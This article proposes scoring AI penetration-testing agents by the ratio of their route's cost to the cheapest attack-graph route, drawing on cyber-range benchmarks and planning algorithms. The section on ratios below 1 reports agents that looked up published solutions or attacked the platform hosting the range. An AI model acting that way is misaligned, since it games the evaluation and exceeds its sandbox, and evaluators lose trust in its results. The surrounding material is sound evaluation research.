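# Scoring the routes of AI intrusion agents against the cheapest route: cost ratios, edge weights and trade-offs

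## What the cost ratio measures

The cost ratio measures how efficiently an AI agent breaks into a test network. It is the cost of the route the agent took to its goal, divided by the cost of the cheapest route available. An agent that took the cheapest route scores 1, and an agent whose route cost three times as much scores 3. "Cost" can mean the number of actions, the time they take, their difficulty or the alerts they set off, and the score depends heavily on which of these the evaluator picks.

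An AI intrusion agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that runs commands on a computer for it. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. A run may repeat this cycle hundreds of times without a person stepping in. Security firms use such agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before attackers do. Criminals could use the same agents without permission, so governments and AI companies test how far new models get in such attacks.

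### Cyber ranges and attack graphs

The tests take place in cyber ranges, which are networks built so that attacks do no harm and the evaluator can record everything. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, experts arrange hosts, services and vulnerabilities into attack chains that begin where the attacker first gets onto the network. The goal might be a protected file, control of one important server, or control of every machine in the range. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for alerts, so an agent could be noisy without consequence.

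An attack graph is a map of such a network from the attacker's side. Its nodes are things an attacker can hold, such as access to a machine, a password or a piece of information, and its edges are the actions that gain more of them. The idea is decades old. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) recounts that Phillips and Swiler introduced it, Sheyner and colleagues generated the graphs automatically, and the tools MulVAL and NetSPA extended the method to larger networks. Researchers have since computed security metrics over whole paths through these graphs, such as the probability that an attacker gets in. Those metrics rate a network, while the cost ratio uses the same kind of graph to rate an attacker.

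AgentCyberRange, a benchmark from Fudan University (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), includes an attack designed as a chain of four actions, each of which is an edge. The agent takes over the server that hosts a company's internal wiki, finds credentials for the company's code repository in the wiki, reads the source code of another application in the repository, and uses a flaw in that code to take over the machine that runs the application. The second and third actions gain only information. Liu, Dai and colleagues report that no agent they tested completed the chain. The agents took over the wiki server but didn't search the wiki properly, so they never found the credentials.

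An edge is a much bigger unit than a command. An agent may scan a machine, try an attack that fails, write a script, fix the script and try again, all to cross one edge. The effort spent on the same edge can also vary between runs. In one AgentCyberRange run, the model GPT-5.5 attacked a message server with a ready-made toolkit and failed; in another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. An evaluator who wants to compare routes therefore has to give each edge a single number, the edge weight, in one stated unit.

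A route is the set of edges an agent used to reach its goal. It excludes side trips that gained nothing useful, and the evaluator has to decide separately whether to count them against the agent.

The evaluator also has to choose a reference graph, the graph treated as the true map of the network. Software can draft one, but the draft needs checking. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack paths for defence exercises, notes that MulVAL, one such tool, works from existing vulnerability data and does not test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Some edges in its graph may therefore not work on the live range, and a "cheapest route" that includes one of them would be a bad baseline for scoring agents.

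### What evaluations report at present

Most published results are success rates. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the metrics used for penetration-testing agents and finds that the completion rate is usually the main one. Because language models vary from run to run, many studies add pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Some studies give partial credit. The AutoPenBench benchmark scores progress from 0 to 1 by how many milestones an agent passed before it failed, and the CHECKMATE framework defines 11 such milestones. Researchers also measure the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes), time, steps and rounds of interaction with the model that an agent uses.

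AgentCyberRange is a good example because Liu and colleagues report nearly all of these. The benchmark has two tracks. In web exploitation, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 18 were undisclosed when the team collected them, 56 were public, and the team planted the other 36. In post-exploitation, agents start from an entry point and try to take over as much as they can of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 hosts in total. An attack chain includes 43 of those hosts, and the other 113 are decoys. Software checks each claimed success, for instance by looking for a marker file that the agent must leave on a machine it controls.

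Liu and colleagues gave six agents the same prompts and budgets: 150 steps for a web task, 500 for a network, and two hours for either. GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, with an average success rate over three attempts of 16.1% on the web track and 31.7% on the networks. With hints about the location and type of the weaknesses, its rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded raises the network rate without hints to 43.9%, which gives an idea of how much luck affects a single run. These models are no longer the strongest, so the rates reflect what agents could do in mid-2026 rather than now.

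Liu and colleagues also plot success against the number of steps taken and list average tokens and minutes. On the networks, GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens and 85 minutes per run. Claude Opus 4.7 used slightly more, 40 million tokens and 92 minutes, and its success rate (15.0%) was less than half that of GPT-5.5.

AI models have improved quickly on AISI's cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI scores incomplete runs by how many of the 32 steps the model completed, and plots the average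 against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million. It expected recent models to get further with a larger token budget.

AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path in a network where the designers had deliberately left none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

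Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other conditions AISI attached to the result. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Such an error would matter a good deal to a cost ratio, because an agent that starts further in has less of the graph to cross. The cheapest route must start from the same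 node as the agent, or the ratio will make the agent look more efficient than it was. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, and each would need its own reference cost.

### What these figures leave out

A success rate can't distinguish between agents that all succeed, as the two Astra models already do on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, reports success rates on simulated network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves very little room for the next model to show improvement.

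The two Astra models still differ in cost and time, and the older one, GPT-6 Astra, cost about 2.6 times as much per solve. It may have taken a longer route through the network, or it may have taken the same route but used more tokens thinking about each action, or its tokens may have cost more. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about a third of that model's median time, also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have found a shorter route, or it may have made fewer mistakes along the usual one. Dollars per solve cannot distinguish these cases, because the figure contains no information about the route.

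A related weakness of raw counts is that nobody knows the lowest count possible. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) describes an agent that cut the number of queries to the model by 50 to 70% on several practice machines where an earlier agent had needed between 112 and 165. The new agent is still wasteful if ten well-chosen queries would be enough to break into these machines, but it is close to the limit if forty are needed. Raw counts are also hard to compare across networks. One of the AgentCyberRange networks has three hosts on its attack chain and several others have six, so 200 steps on the first is a quite different performance from 200 steps on one of the others.

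Agents do seem to waste effort. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 28 systems and ran five of them on three benchmarks. They trace one class of failure to agents that cannot judge how hard a task is while working on it, and so spend effort on unpromising branches until they run out of context, the text a model can process at once. On Liu and colleagues' networks, agents similarly spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. They also repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services that exist only to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs. Both teams looked mainly at failures, but successful agents can be wasteful too. An agent that reaches the goal after detours and alarms is given the same success score as one that goes straight there without setting off any.

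No public intrusion benchmark appears to report a cost ratio as a standard score, and Peng and colleagues' list of metrics does not include one. The closest entries are search statistics from Deng and colleagues' agent, such as how many branches it explored and how often it backtracked, and RefPentester, a study that compares an agent's behaviour on a single machine with reference attack trajectories. Neither divides a cost by the lowest possible cost.

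The likeliest reason, I would guess if one had to name it, is the price of the map.

Calculating a cost ratio requires a graph of the whole network with a weight on every edge, whereas a success rate requires only a check at the finish. For The Last Ones, the designers' 32-step chain could serve as a first draft of the graph. Zero Energy has no planted route, so someone would have to work out the possible routes afterwards, partly from what the models found. Unplanned routes are a problem for existing scores too. Liu and colleagues warn that their checks may undercount valid attack paths other than the intended ones.

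### The ratio and an example

In one line:

**cost ratio = agent's cost ÷ reference cost**

The reference cost is the cost of the cheapest route in the reference graph, and it must use the same edge weight as the cost of the agent's route. The best ratio to expect is 1, and higher ratios are worse. A ratio below 1 means that the agent found something missing from the graph, or that the graph assigns too high a cost to an action.

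The following network is invented and small enough to check by hand. Three routes, P, Q and R, lead from the start to the goal and share no edges. Each edge counts as one action and also has three numbers: the minutes the action takes to carry out, the hours a human expert would need to work out how to do it (a measure of difficulty), and the average number of alerts it raises, which can be a fraction.

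| Route | Actions | Minutes | Expert hours | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Q | 3 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| R | 4 | 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 |

Route P is short, but its second action is very hard. Route Q is fast but easy to detect. Route R is a long series of slow, easy actions that few people would notice. If an agent takes route P and the evaluator measures cost in minutes, P takes 60 and the cheapest route, Q, takes 24, so the agent's cost ratio is 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5. If the evaluator counts actions instead, P is the cheapest route and the same run gets a perfect score of 1.

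## Finding the cheapest route in the reference graph

The example network has only three routes, so an evaluator can add up the cost of each and pick the cheapest. Listing every route becomes impractical in larger graphs. An attack with ten stages and three alternative actions at each stage has only 30 edges, but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. The difficulty of finding the cheapest route depends mainly on whether an action can require several preconditions at once and whether it can fail.

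### Actions that need one thing

In the simplest graphs, each action needs one thing that the attacker already holds and gains one new thing. Dijkstra's algorithm can then find the reference cost the way it finds the shortest route on a road map, with edge weights in place of distances. The algorithm keeps a list of the nodes it has reached and the lowest cost it has found for each. It repeatedly picks the node with the lowest cost that is not yet final, marks that cost as final, and looks at the actions available from there. If an action reaches a new node, or reaches a known node at a lower cost than before, the algorithm updates the list. It stops when the goal's cost is final.

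The table shows the algorithm running on the example network, with minutes as weights. P1 is the node that the first action on route P reaches, Q1 and Q2 are the nodes along route Q, and R1 is the first node on route R.

| Step | Node made final | Cost | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | Q1 (8), P1 (20), R1 (25) |
| 2 | Q1 | 8 | Q2 (16), P1 (20), R1 (25) |
| 3 | Q2 | 16 | P1 (20), goal (24), R1 (25) |
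| 4 | P1 | 20 | goal (24), R1 (25) |
| 5 | Goal | 24 | R1 (25) |

At step 4 the algorithm finds a route to the goal through P1 that takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes, so it keeps the earlier total of 24 minutes. It never examines the last three actions on route R, because reaching R1 alone takes 25 minutes. Skipping them is safe as long as no action has a negative weight, which holds when weights measure actions, minutes, expert hours or alerts. If the algorithm also records which action gave each node its lowest total, the evaluator can trace the route back from the goal.

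Core IMPACT, a commercial penetration-testing tool from Core Security, uses a model this simple, which Hoffmann (2015) describes in *Simulated Penetration Testing*. Each exploit requires control of one machine and gives control of another. It also requires the right operating system and software version on the target, but these don't change during the attack, so the evaluator can check them beforehand and leave out the exploits that can't work. Two machines may still have several edges between them, one for each exploit that works. Hoffmann points out that if the attacker has a single goal machine, the cheapest attack is the shortest path through this graph.

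### Actions that need several things

Logging into a server might require both a password and a network position that can reach the server. An action like this joins two nodes to a third, and a graph with such edges is a hypergraph. Working out the cost of each requirement separately and adding the results counts shared steps more than once.

Suppose a foothold in the network costs 10. From the foothold, the attacker can get the password for 1 and the network position for another 1, and the final login, which needs both, costs 1. The password and the position each cost 11 if the foothold is included, so adding both to the login gives 11 + 11 + 1 = 23. But the attacker needs the foothold only once, so the true cost is 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13. If the evaluator uses 23 as the reference cost, an agent that takes the cheapest route gets a cost ratio of 13 ÷ 23 = 0.57 instead of 1.

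Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Trees of Shortest Paths vs. Steiner Trees*, discuss the same error in planning software, which guides its search with such estimates. One alternative is to use the highest requirement cost instead of the sum. In the example this gives 11 + 1 = 12, which is slightly too low. The true cost always lies between the two estimates, so they provide a quick check on a more careful calculation.

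A better method is to collect all the steps on the cheapest route to each requirement, remove the duplicates and add up the costs of the rest. This gives the correct 13 here, but it can fail when the cheapest routes to the separate requirements don't overlap. In an example from Keyder and Geffner, two targets each cost 5 to reach directly. An intermediate point costs 4 to reach, and each target costs 2 more from there. The direct route is cheaper for either target alone (5 against 6), so the method picks both direct routes, at a total of 10. Going through the intermediate point to reach both costs 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. The method misses this because it never accepts a more expensive route to one target to lower the total for both.

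No known method is fast on every graph of this kind. An attack tree breaks a goal down into smaller ones. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches of the tree share steps, even if the tree combines goals only with "all of these" and "any of these". If a problem is NP-hard, a method that solves every case quickly would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems.

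Cyber ranges are often small enough for an exact search. The evaluator can run Dijkstra's algorithm on sets of things the attacker holds, instead of on single nodes. In the password example, the attacker starts with nothing and gets the foothold at a cost of 10. Adding the password brings the total to 11, the network position brings it to 12, and the login brings it to 13. The foothold stays in the set, so the search counts its cost only once. However, the number of possible sets grows quickly. With 20 things to hold there are at most 2²⁰ sets, about a million, which an ordinary computer can handle, but with 40 there could be about a trillion. Many of those sets can't occur, because the attacker needs some things before getting others, but a large network can still have too many to search.

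If the search doesn't finish, the evaluator can report a range for the cost ratio. Suppose the best route found so far costs 13 and a lower bound on the true minimum is 12. An agent whose route costs 26 then has a ratio between 26 ÷ 13 = 2 and 26 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.17, which is precise enough for most comparisons.

### Several goals, and gains that can be lost

Hoffmann classifies models of penetration testing by how their actions work and by what the attacker is uncertain about. This gives nine types of problem, which the table describes in simplified terms.

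| Uncertainty | Each action goes from one machine to another | Actions may need several things, and gains are never lost | Actions may also undo gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest path | Cheapest set of steps, with shared steps counted once | General planning |
| Actions may fail | Shortest path with edges that may turn out to be blocked | Cheapest plan for what to try after each failure | The same, with losses |
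| The network is partly unknown | The same, with scans that reveal more about the network | A plan that mixes scans and attacks | The same, with losses |

The problems get harder towards the bottom and the right. An evaluator who knows the whole range can usually stay in the top row and should stay as far left as the range allows.

Even the simple model can be hard to solve when there are several goals. If an agent has to take over several machines, the evaluator needs the cheapest set of edges that connects the start to all of them, possibly through machines that aren't goals. This is the Steiner tree problem, and the example with costs of 8 and 10 is a small instance. Hoffmann notes that the problem remains tractable if the number of goals is fixed, but becomes hard if the number can grow with the network. On AgentCyberRange the agent should take over every host on the attack chain, but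 each network has only three to six such hosts, so the evaluator could find the cheapest tree without much trouble. The problem also becomes easy if every node in the graph is a goal, because the evaluator no longer has to decide which intermediate nodes to include.

To handle several goals, Keyder and Geffner add an imaginary zero-cost final action that requires all of them. Any method that handles actions with several requirements can then handle several goals too.

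All of these methods except general planning assume that the attacker never loses anything once gained. The cheapest route then never repeats an action, and its cost is the sum of its edge weights, whatever order the attacker uses the edges in. The attacker can also return to an earlier foothold at no added cost. Hoffmann considers the assumption reasonable because attackers rarely lose passwords and access rights, and many attack-graph researchers have adopted it. As an exception, he notes that an exploit may crash the machine it targets.

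Language-model agents have run into other exceptions. In the *AEGIS* graph, a successful exploit adds control of a machine and a failed one changes nothing. But when the AEGIS team tested an existing agent, OpenHands, its connections to machines it had broken into became unstable eight times over three runs. The agent repeated the exploit whenever a connection died, whereas a skilled tester would usually have stabilized the connection first. Liu and colleagues explain that AgentCyberRange deliberately causes such losses by restarting some of its hosts periodically, so an agent has to set up a way back in.

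Agents can also lose information when the network hasn't changed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which pits attacking agents against defending ones, a program that compressed an agent's history discarded passwords and scan results. The agent then repeated scans and attacks it had already completed.

If we used a rule to decide, I would include losses that any attacker would face in the reference cost and exclude those that come from the agent's own design.

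On a range where hosts restart, for instance, the evaluator can add an action that secures a way back in and make later actions require it. But if an agent forgets a password, the evaluator should count the steps it takes to find it again against the agent, because the cheapest route has no such steps. If an exploit can crash a machine that another route needs, the order of the actions matters, so the evaluator has to use general planning or leave that exploit out of the graph.

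### Actions that can fail

Suppose an attacker can get onto a server with either of two actions. One takes 10 minutes and works with probability 0.5, and the other takes 4 minutes and works with probability 0.1. The attacker tries one and moves on to the other only if the first fails. Starting with the 10-minute action takes 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 minutes on average. Starting with the 4-minute action takes 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 minutes, so the attacker should try the 10-minute action first.

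*Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013) covers planning methods for such cases that Sarraute developed with Gerardo Richarte and Jorge Lucangeli Obes. Their rule is to divide each action's cost by its probability of success and try the actions from smallest result to largest. Here the results are 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 and 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40.

The proof compares the expected cost of trying two neighbouring actions in either order. Let action A cost *a* and succeed with probability *p*, and let action B cost *b* and succeed with probability *q*. Trying A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and trying B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first expression is smaller exactly when *a*/*p* is smaller than *b*/*q*. In a longer list, the swap doesn't affect the actions before the pair, or those after it, because the attacker reaches the later ones only if both A and B fail, which is equally likely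 in either order. Any list that breaks the rule therefore has a neighbouring pair whose swap makes it cheaper, and repeating such swaps leads to the sorted list.

The argument assumes that the actions succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful when two exploits rely on the same version of the same program, because if one fails, the other is less likely to work.

Sarraute splits planning for a whole network into two levels. The planner first finds good strategies for getting from one machine to another, then combines them into a plan for the whole attack. It handled scenarios with up to 1,000 machines.

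An expected cost is an awkward reference for a single run because the score depends partly on luck. An agent whose 10-minute action works straight away scores 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, although its strategy was no better than the reference. An agent that tries the actions in the wrong order scores 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 if the 4-minute action happens to work. Luck evens out over many runs, but only if the evaluator includes the failures. Both actions fail in 45% of runs, and the 12 minutes include the time spent in those runs. An agent that uses the best order averages only about 10.4 minutes in its successful runs, so scoring just those runs against 12 would give it about 0.86.

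Often the evaluator can avoid expected costs. Sarraute argues that the target's configuration fully determines whether an exploit works, and that the uncertainty comes from the attacker's incomplete knowledge of that configuration. The evaluator of a cyber range can look it up. If the 10-minute action works on this server and the other doesn't, the reference cost is 10 and the first agent scores exactly 1. Hoffmann makes a similar assumption but allows that some outcomes depend on details such as which programs are running. Only actions that remain unpredictable on a known machine need a probability in the reference graph.

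Those probabilities shouldn't include the agent's own mistakes. If the evaluator estimated them from the attempts of language-model agents, the agents' usual mistakes would raise the reference cost, and clumsy agents would look more efficient than they are.

Even when actions have certain outcomes, an agent that plays perfectly may not reach a ratio of 1, because the evaluator computes the reference cost with full knowledge of the network and the agent starts with almost none. Suppose three servers look identical, only one has a flaw, and testing a server takes 5 minutes. The reference cost is 5 minutes, but the best possible agent needs 5, 10 or 15 minutes with equal probability, which averages 10 and gives an average ratio of 2. A reference that allowed for this would have to model what the agent knows at each point. Hoffmann reports that he and his colleagues tried such a model and found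 it infeasible for more than one machine at a time. The model also needs a starting estimate of what an attacker believes about the network, and he says where to get one is a wide open question. The evaluator can still compare agents on the same network, since they all start with the same disadvantage, but a ratio of 2 doesn't prove that an agent wasted half its effort.

### Building the graph from tested exploits

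If the reference graph includes an edge that doesn't work on the live range, the reference cost can be too low even with the best algorithm. The only sign of this error is that no agent's cost ratio gets close to 1.

*AEGIS* guards against it by testing exploits before adding them to the graph. Its system scans every machine with administrator access and searches public sources for exploits that fit the installed software. A language-model agent then tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall elsewhere can't make a working exploit look broken. The agent has to create a file on the target to show that the exploit worked, and the system checks for the file directly instead of relying on the agent's report. Each working exploit becomes an edge that lists the access and network connections it needs, the access it gains and a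 confidence score. Ordinary and administrator access to the same machine count as separate levels of access in the graph.

The AEGIS team used the system on a 46-host network built for a Singaporean defence exercise. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for the exercise by hand, and the team says AEGIS cuts the work from months to days. A reference graph would then take much less work to build, but AEGIS looks for workable attack paths and doesn't try to prove that any of them is the cheapest.

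AEGIS's graph also has no edges for some techniques, because AEGIS works mainly from published exploits and moves to one machine at a time. For example, one of the two attack paths that the experts wrote exploited no catalogued software flaws. It relied on the design of Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on Windows networks, and spread to 28 hosts. A single action that takes over many machines could greatly change the reference cost, particularly if the evaluator counts actions.

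A failed test doesn't prove that an edge is missing, since the agent testing it may have made a mistake. An evaluator should have a person check failed exploits that would shorten the cheapest route, and should run the final route from start to finish. A complete run confirms that the reference cost is achievable, though a cheaper route may still exist.

### Routes that the graph lacks

In practice, then, the reference is usually the cheapest known route, and agents do find things that the designers missed. Liu and colleagues found that agents on the web track of AgentCyberRange reported real vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's list. Some were public flaws that the team hadn't labelled. Others were new, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation, that let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be. The team checked the new flaws by hand and recommends keeping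 such findings separate from the main score.

Collecting routes from many agent runs helps, but the runs may all miss the same route. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human penetration testers working with and without a language model, found that many of those with access to the model followed similar routes. Two testers without it got into the internal networks through a gateway device. Nobody with the model succeeded that way, and the model tried it for only one tester, who had told it to. A reference graph should therefore draw on human testers and several models.

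If the weights are right and the known route works, a missing route can only make the reference cost too high, so the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one. Suppose the best known route takes 24 minutes, an undiscovered one takes 18, and an agent takes 36. The evaluator reports 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5, while the true ratio is 36 ÷ 18 = 2. The error changes every agent's ratio on that network by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because one graph may be much more complete than another.

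### What to do with a ratio below 1

When a ratio is below 1, the evaluator should inspect the run and the graph before concluding that the agent found a new route. The cause may instead be a lucky outcome, steps counted twice, a weight that is too high, or a mismatch between the starting points of the agent and the graph.

The agent may also have gone outside the test. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 collected 19 of 27 flags (hidden strings that prove a machine was compromised) on a practice network called Dante. The researchers later discovered that it had looked up published solutions and accepted only 14 of the flags. Other agents in the study attacked the platform hosting the range when they couldn't reach their intended targets. Shortcuts like these could have very low weights in the graph, but including them would make cheating the standard for other agents.

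If the route is legitimate, the evaluator can cap the score at 1 (as SPL does), add the new edge and rescore every agent, or report the ratio as it is. Suppose an agent on the example network discovers an action that leads from Q1 straight to the goal in 10 minutes. Its route takes 8 + 10 = 18 minutes, and the choices give these results:

| Agent's route | Minutes | Ratio as found | Capped at 1 | Rescored with the new edge |
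|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Q | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| New route | 18 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Capping the ratio is simple, but it hides the difference between the agent that found the shortcut and the one that took route Q. Reporting the ratio as found preserves that difference and leaves earlier results unchanged, but a ratio of 1 no longer means the best known route. Rescoring preserves the difference and makes 1 mean the best known route again, but it changes published scores.

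Rescoring is usually the best choice once someone has confirmed that the new action works. It takes little effort because only the reference cost changes. The evaluator should rerun the search on the whole graph, since a new edge can shorten other routes too, and should publish the graph's version number with every score. Older runs can be rescored only if the shortcut existed when they took place. If the range has changed since then, the old and new versions need separate reference costs.

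## Turning costs into a score for one run and for many

An evaluator who has the reference cost can score a single run in four ways. The table shows all four scores for the routes of the example network, with minutes as the edge weight and a reference cost of 24.

| Route | Minutes | Cost ratio (cost ÷ reference) | Inverse ratio (reference ÷ cost) | Difference (cost − reference) | Log ratio (log₂ of the cost ratio) |
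|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 60 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 36 | 1.32 |
| R | 100 | 4.17 | 0.24 | 76 | 2.06 |

The cost ratio is the easiest to read, but it has no upper limit, so one very bad run can dominate an average. The inverse ratio normally stays between 0 and 1, which leaves 0 free for failed runs, but it gives bad runs similar scores. A run at 10 times the reference cost scores 0.1 and a run at 100 times scores 0.01, which is about the same gap as between a perfect run and one 10% above the reference cost.

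The difference keeps its unit, so it suits questions about budgets. It also works when the reference cost is zero. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark in which agents arrange car rides, uses it to count tool calls and turns of dialogue above the lowest number a human needed. On one task, a small model made 25 tool calls, 18 more than the human minimum, but used no extra turns of dialogue. It had guessed wrongly in five searches before using the destination it was given. Differences are hard to compare across tasks, because 18 extra calls matter much more when the minimum is 7 than when it is 700.

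With the log ratio, each doubling of the cost adds 1 to the score, and a run at half the reference cost scores −1. Multiplying or dividing the cost by the same factor moves the score up or down by the same amount. This makes the log ratio the best form for averaging and for statistics, although few readers find it intuitive. An evaluator can average the log ratios and convert the result back to a ratio.

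On a single network, all four scores rank agents in the same order as raw cost, because the reference cost is the same for every agent. An evaluator doesn't need an attack graph to see that 24 minutes is better than 60. The reference cost matters when the evaluator reads a score on its own or combines scores from several networks.

### What to count as the agent's cost

The agent's cost can include everything it did, or only the actions that the goal depended on, which make up its route. To find the route, the evaluator works backwards through the log from the goal, keeping the action that gained it, then the actions that gained whatever that action needed, and so on to the start.

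Suppose an agent on the example network takes the first action on route Q (8 minutes) and abandons it. It then switches to route P, fails once at the second action (40 minutes) and succeeds on the next try. Its route is P, which costs 60 minutes, but the whole run took 8 + 40 + 60 = 108 minutes. The route gives a cost ratio of 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5, and the whole run gives 108 ÷ 24 = 4.5. A simple identity connects the two:

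**total cost ÷ reference = (route cost ÷ reference) × (total cost ÷ route cost)**

Here 4.5 = 2.5 × 1.8. The 2.5 measures how well the agent chose its route, and the 1.8 measures how much it spent on everything else.

If the score uses only route cost, an agent could attack every machine on the network, then take the cheapest route and still score a perfect 1. Using total cost instead can worsen an agent's score too much, because total cost also depends on how much else there is on the network to investigate. *RangeFactory* (2026), a set of 1,148 automatically built cyber ranges, places each of its attack chains in several surrounding networks. With a larger surrounding network, the median number of tool calls rose by 51 to 74% and the running time by 71 to 84%, even though the researchers had told the agents which services to target and which vulnerabilities they had. The agents spent the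 extra effort on background machines. If the chain itself is the cheapest route, the reference cost is the same in both networks, so the total-cost ratio gets worse only because the agent has more to investigate.

The same happens with the three identical servers from the previous section, where the best possible agent's route always has a ratio of 1 but its total-cost ratio averages 2.

It is best to publish both figures and call only the first the cost ratio, since it measures the route. When the weight is noise, the total matters more, because defenders also see the alerts from side trips. Failed attempts also need a weight, which the graph doesn't supply. The log records how many minutes they took, but for a weight such as expert hours, the evaluator has to choose a value and report it.

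Other evaluations of AI agents draw similar distinctions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) merges several human solutions to a task into a graph of the evidence needed, then labels every tool call as effective, redundant, a repeat or an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the length of the shortest successful trajectory by the number of actions the agent took, and adds a redundancy rate, the share of actions that appear in no optimal trajectory. In penetration testing, Peng and colleagues describe two frameworks, PTFusion and AutoAttacker, that use one raw count to judge the planner's strategy and another to judge how efficiently the agent carries it out. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) gives credit only for completed milestones of a reference exploit. This measures progress well, but an agent that finds a different route may get little credit.

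The evaluator also has to decide when to stop counting costs. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends judging the path of a robot navigating a building when the robot declares that it has finished, because a robot that only reaches the goal by chance hasn't understood the task. By the same rule, if an intrusion agent reads the target file and then scans the network for another hour without recognizing that it has reached its goal, its total cost should include that hour.

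### Precedents in planning, robotics and network defence

The International Planning Competition (IPC) has scored programs this way since 2008. The programs receive a description of a problem, such as delivering packages with a few trucks, and must find a sequence of actions that solves it. IPC's *Evaluation schema* for that year gave each program 30 minutes per problem and used this score:

**IPC score = sum over problems of (reference cost ÷ plan cost), with 0 for unsolved problems**

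Running time didn't affect the score as long as the program finished within the limit. The organisers used specialised solvers to look for an optimal plan for every problem. Where they couldn't find one, they used the best plan that they or any competitor had found as the reference. An evaluator with an incomplete attack graph may similarly have to use the best known route as the reference.

The International Planning Competition still used this formula in 2023. *IPC 2023* (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023) describes a track with 90 test problems in each of ten domains, so a perfect score was 900. The winning program, GOFAI, scored 508.5. The organisers scored speed separately, as 1 − log(T) ÷ log(1800) for a solution found in T seconds, so halving the time always added about 0.09. Both scores produced the same ranking, and the organisers gave awards only for plan quality. *IPC-23 Numeric Track*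 (Espasa and Scala, 2023) reports that the competition's numeric track also scored plan cost and speed separately and named a winner for each.

In robot navigation the usual score is SPL, success weighted by path length. Anderson and colleagues wanted a single number that reflects both whether an agent arrives and how directly it got there:

**SPL = (1 ÷ N) × sum over runs of S × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ)**

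N is the number of runs, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took. Taking the larger of p and ℓ caps each run's score at 1. The IPC score is the same except that it has no cap and uses a sum instead of an average. For intrusion agents, ℓ becomes the reference cost and p becomes the cost of the agent's route.

An agent that takes the perfect route in half of its runs and fails in the other half has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds at double the necessary cost. Anderson and colleagues give both cases as examples without objecting to them, but anyone judging a security risk would want to tell the two agents apart, because the second gets in every time.

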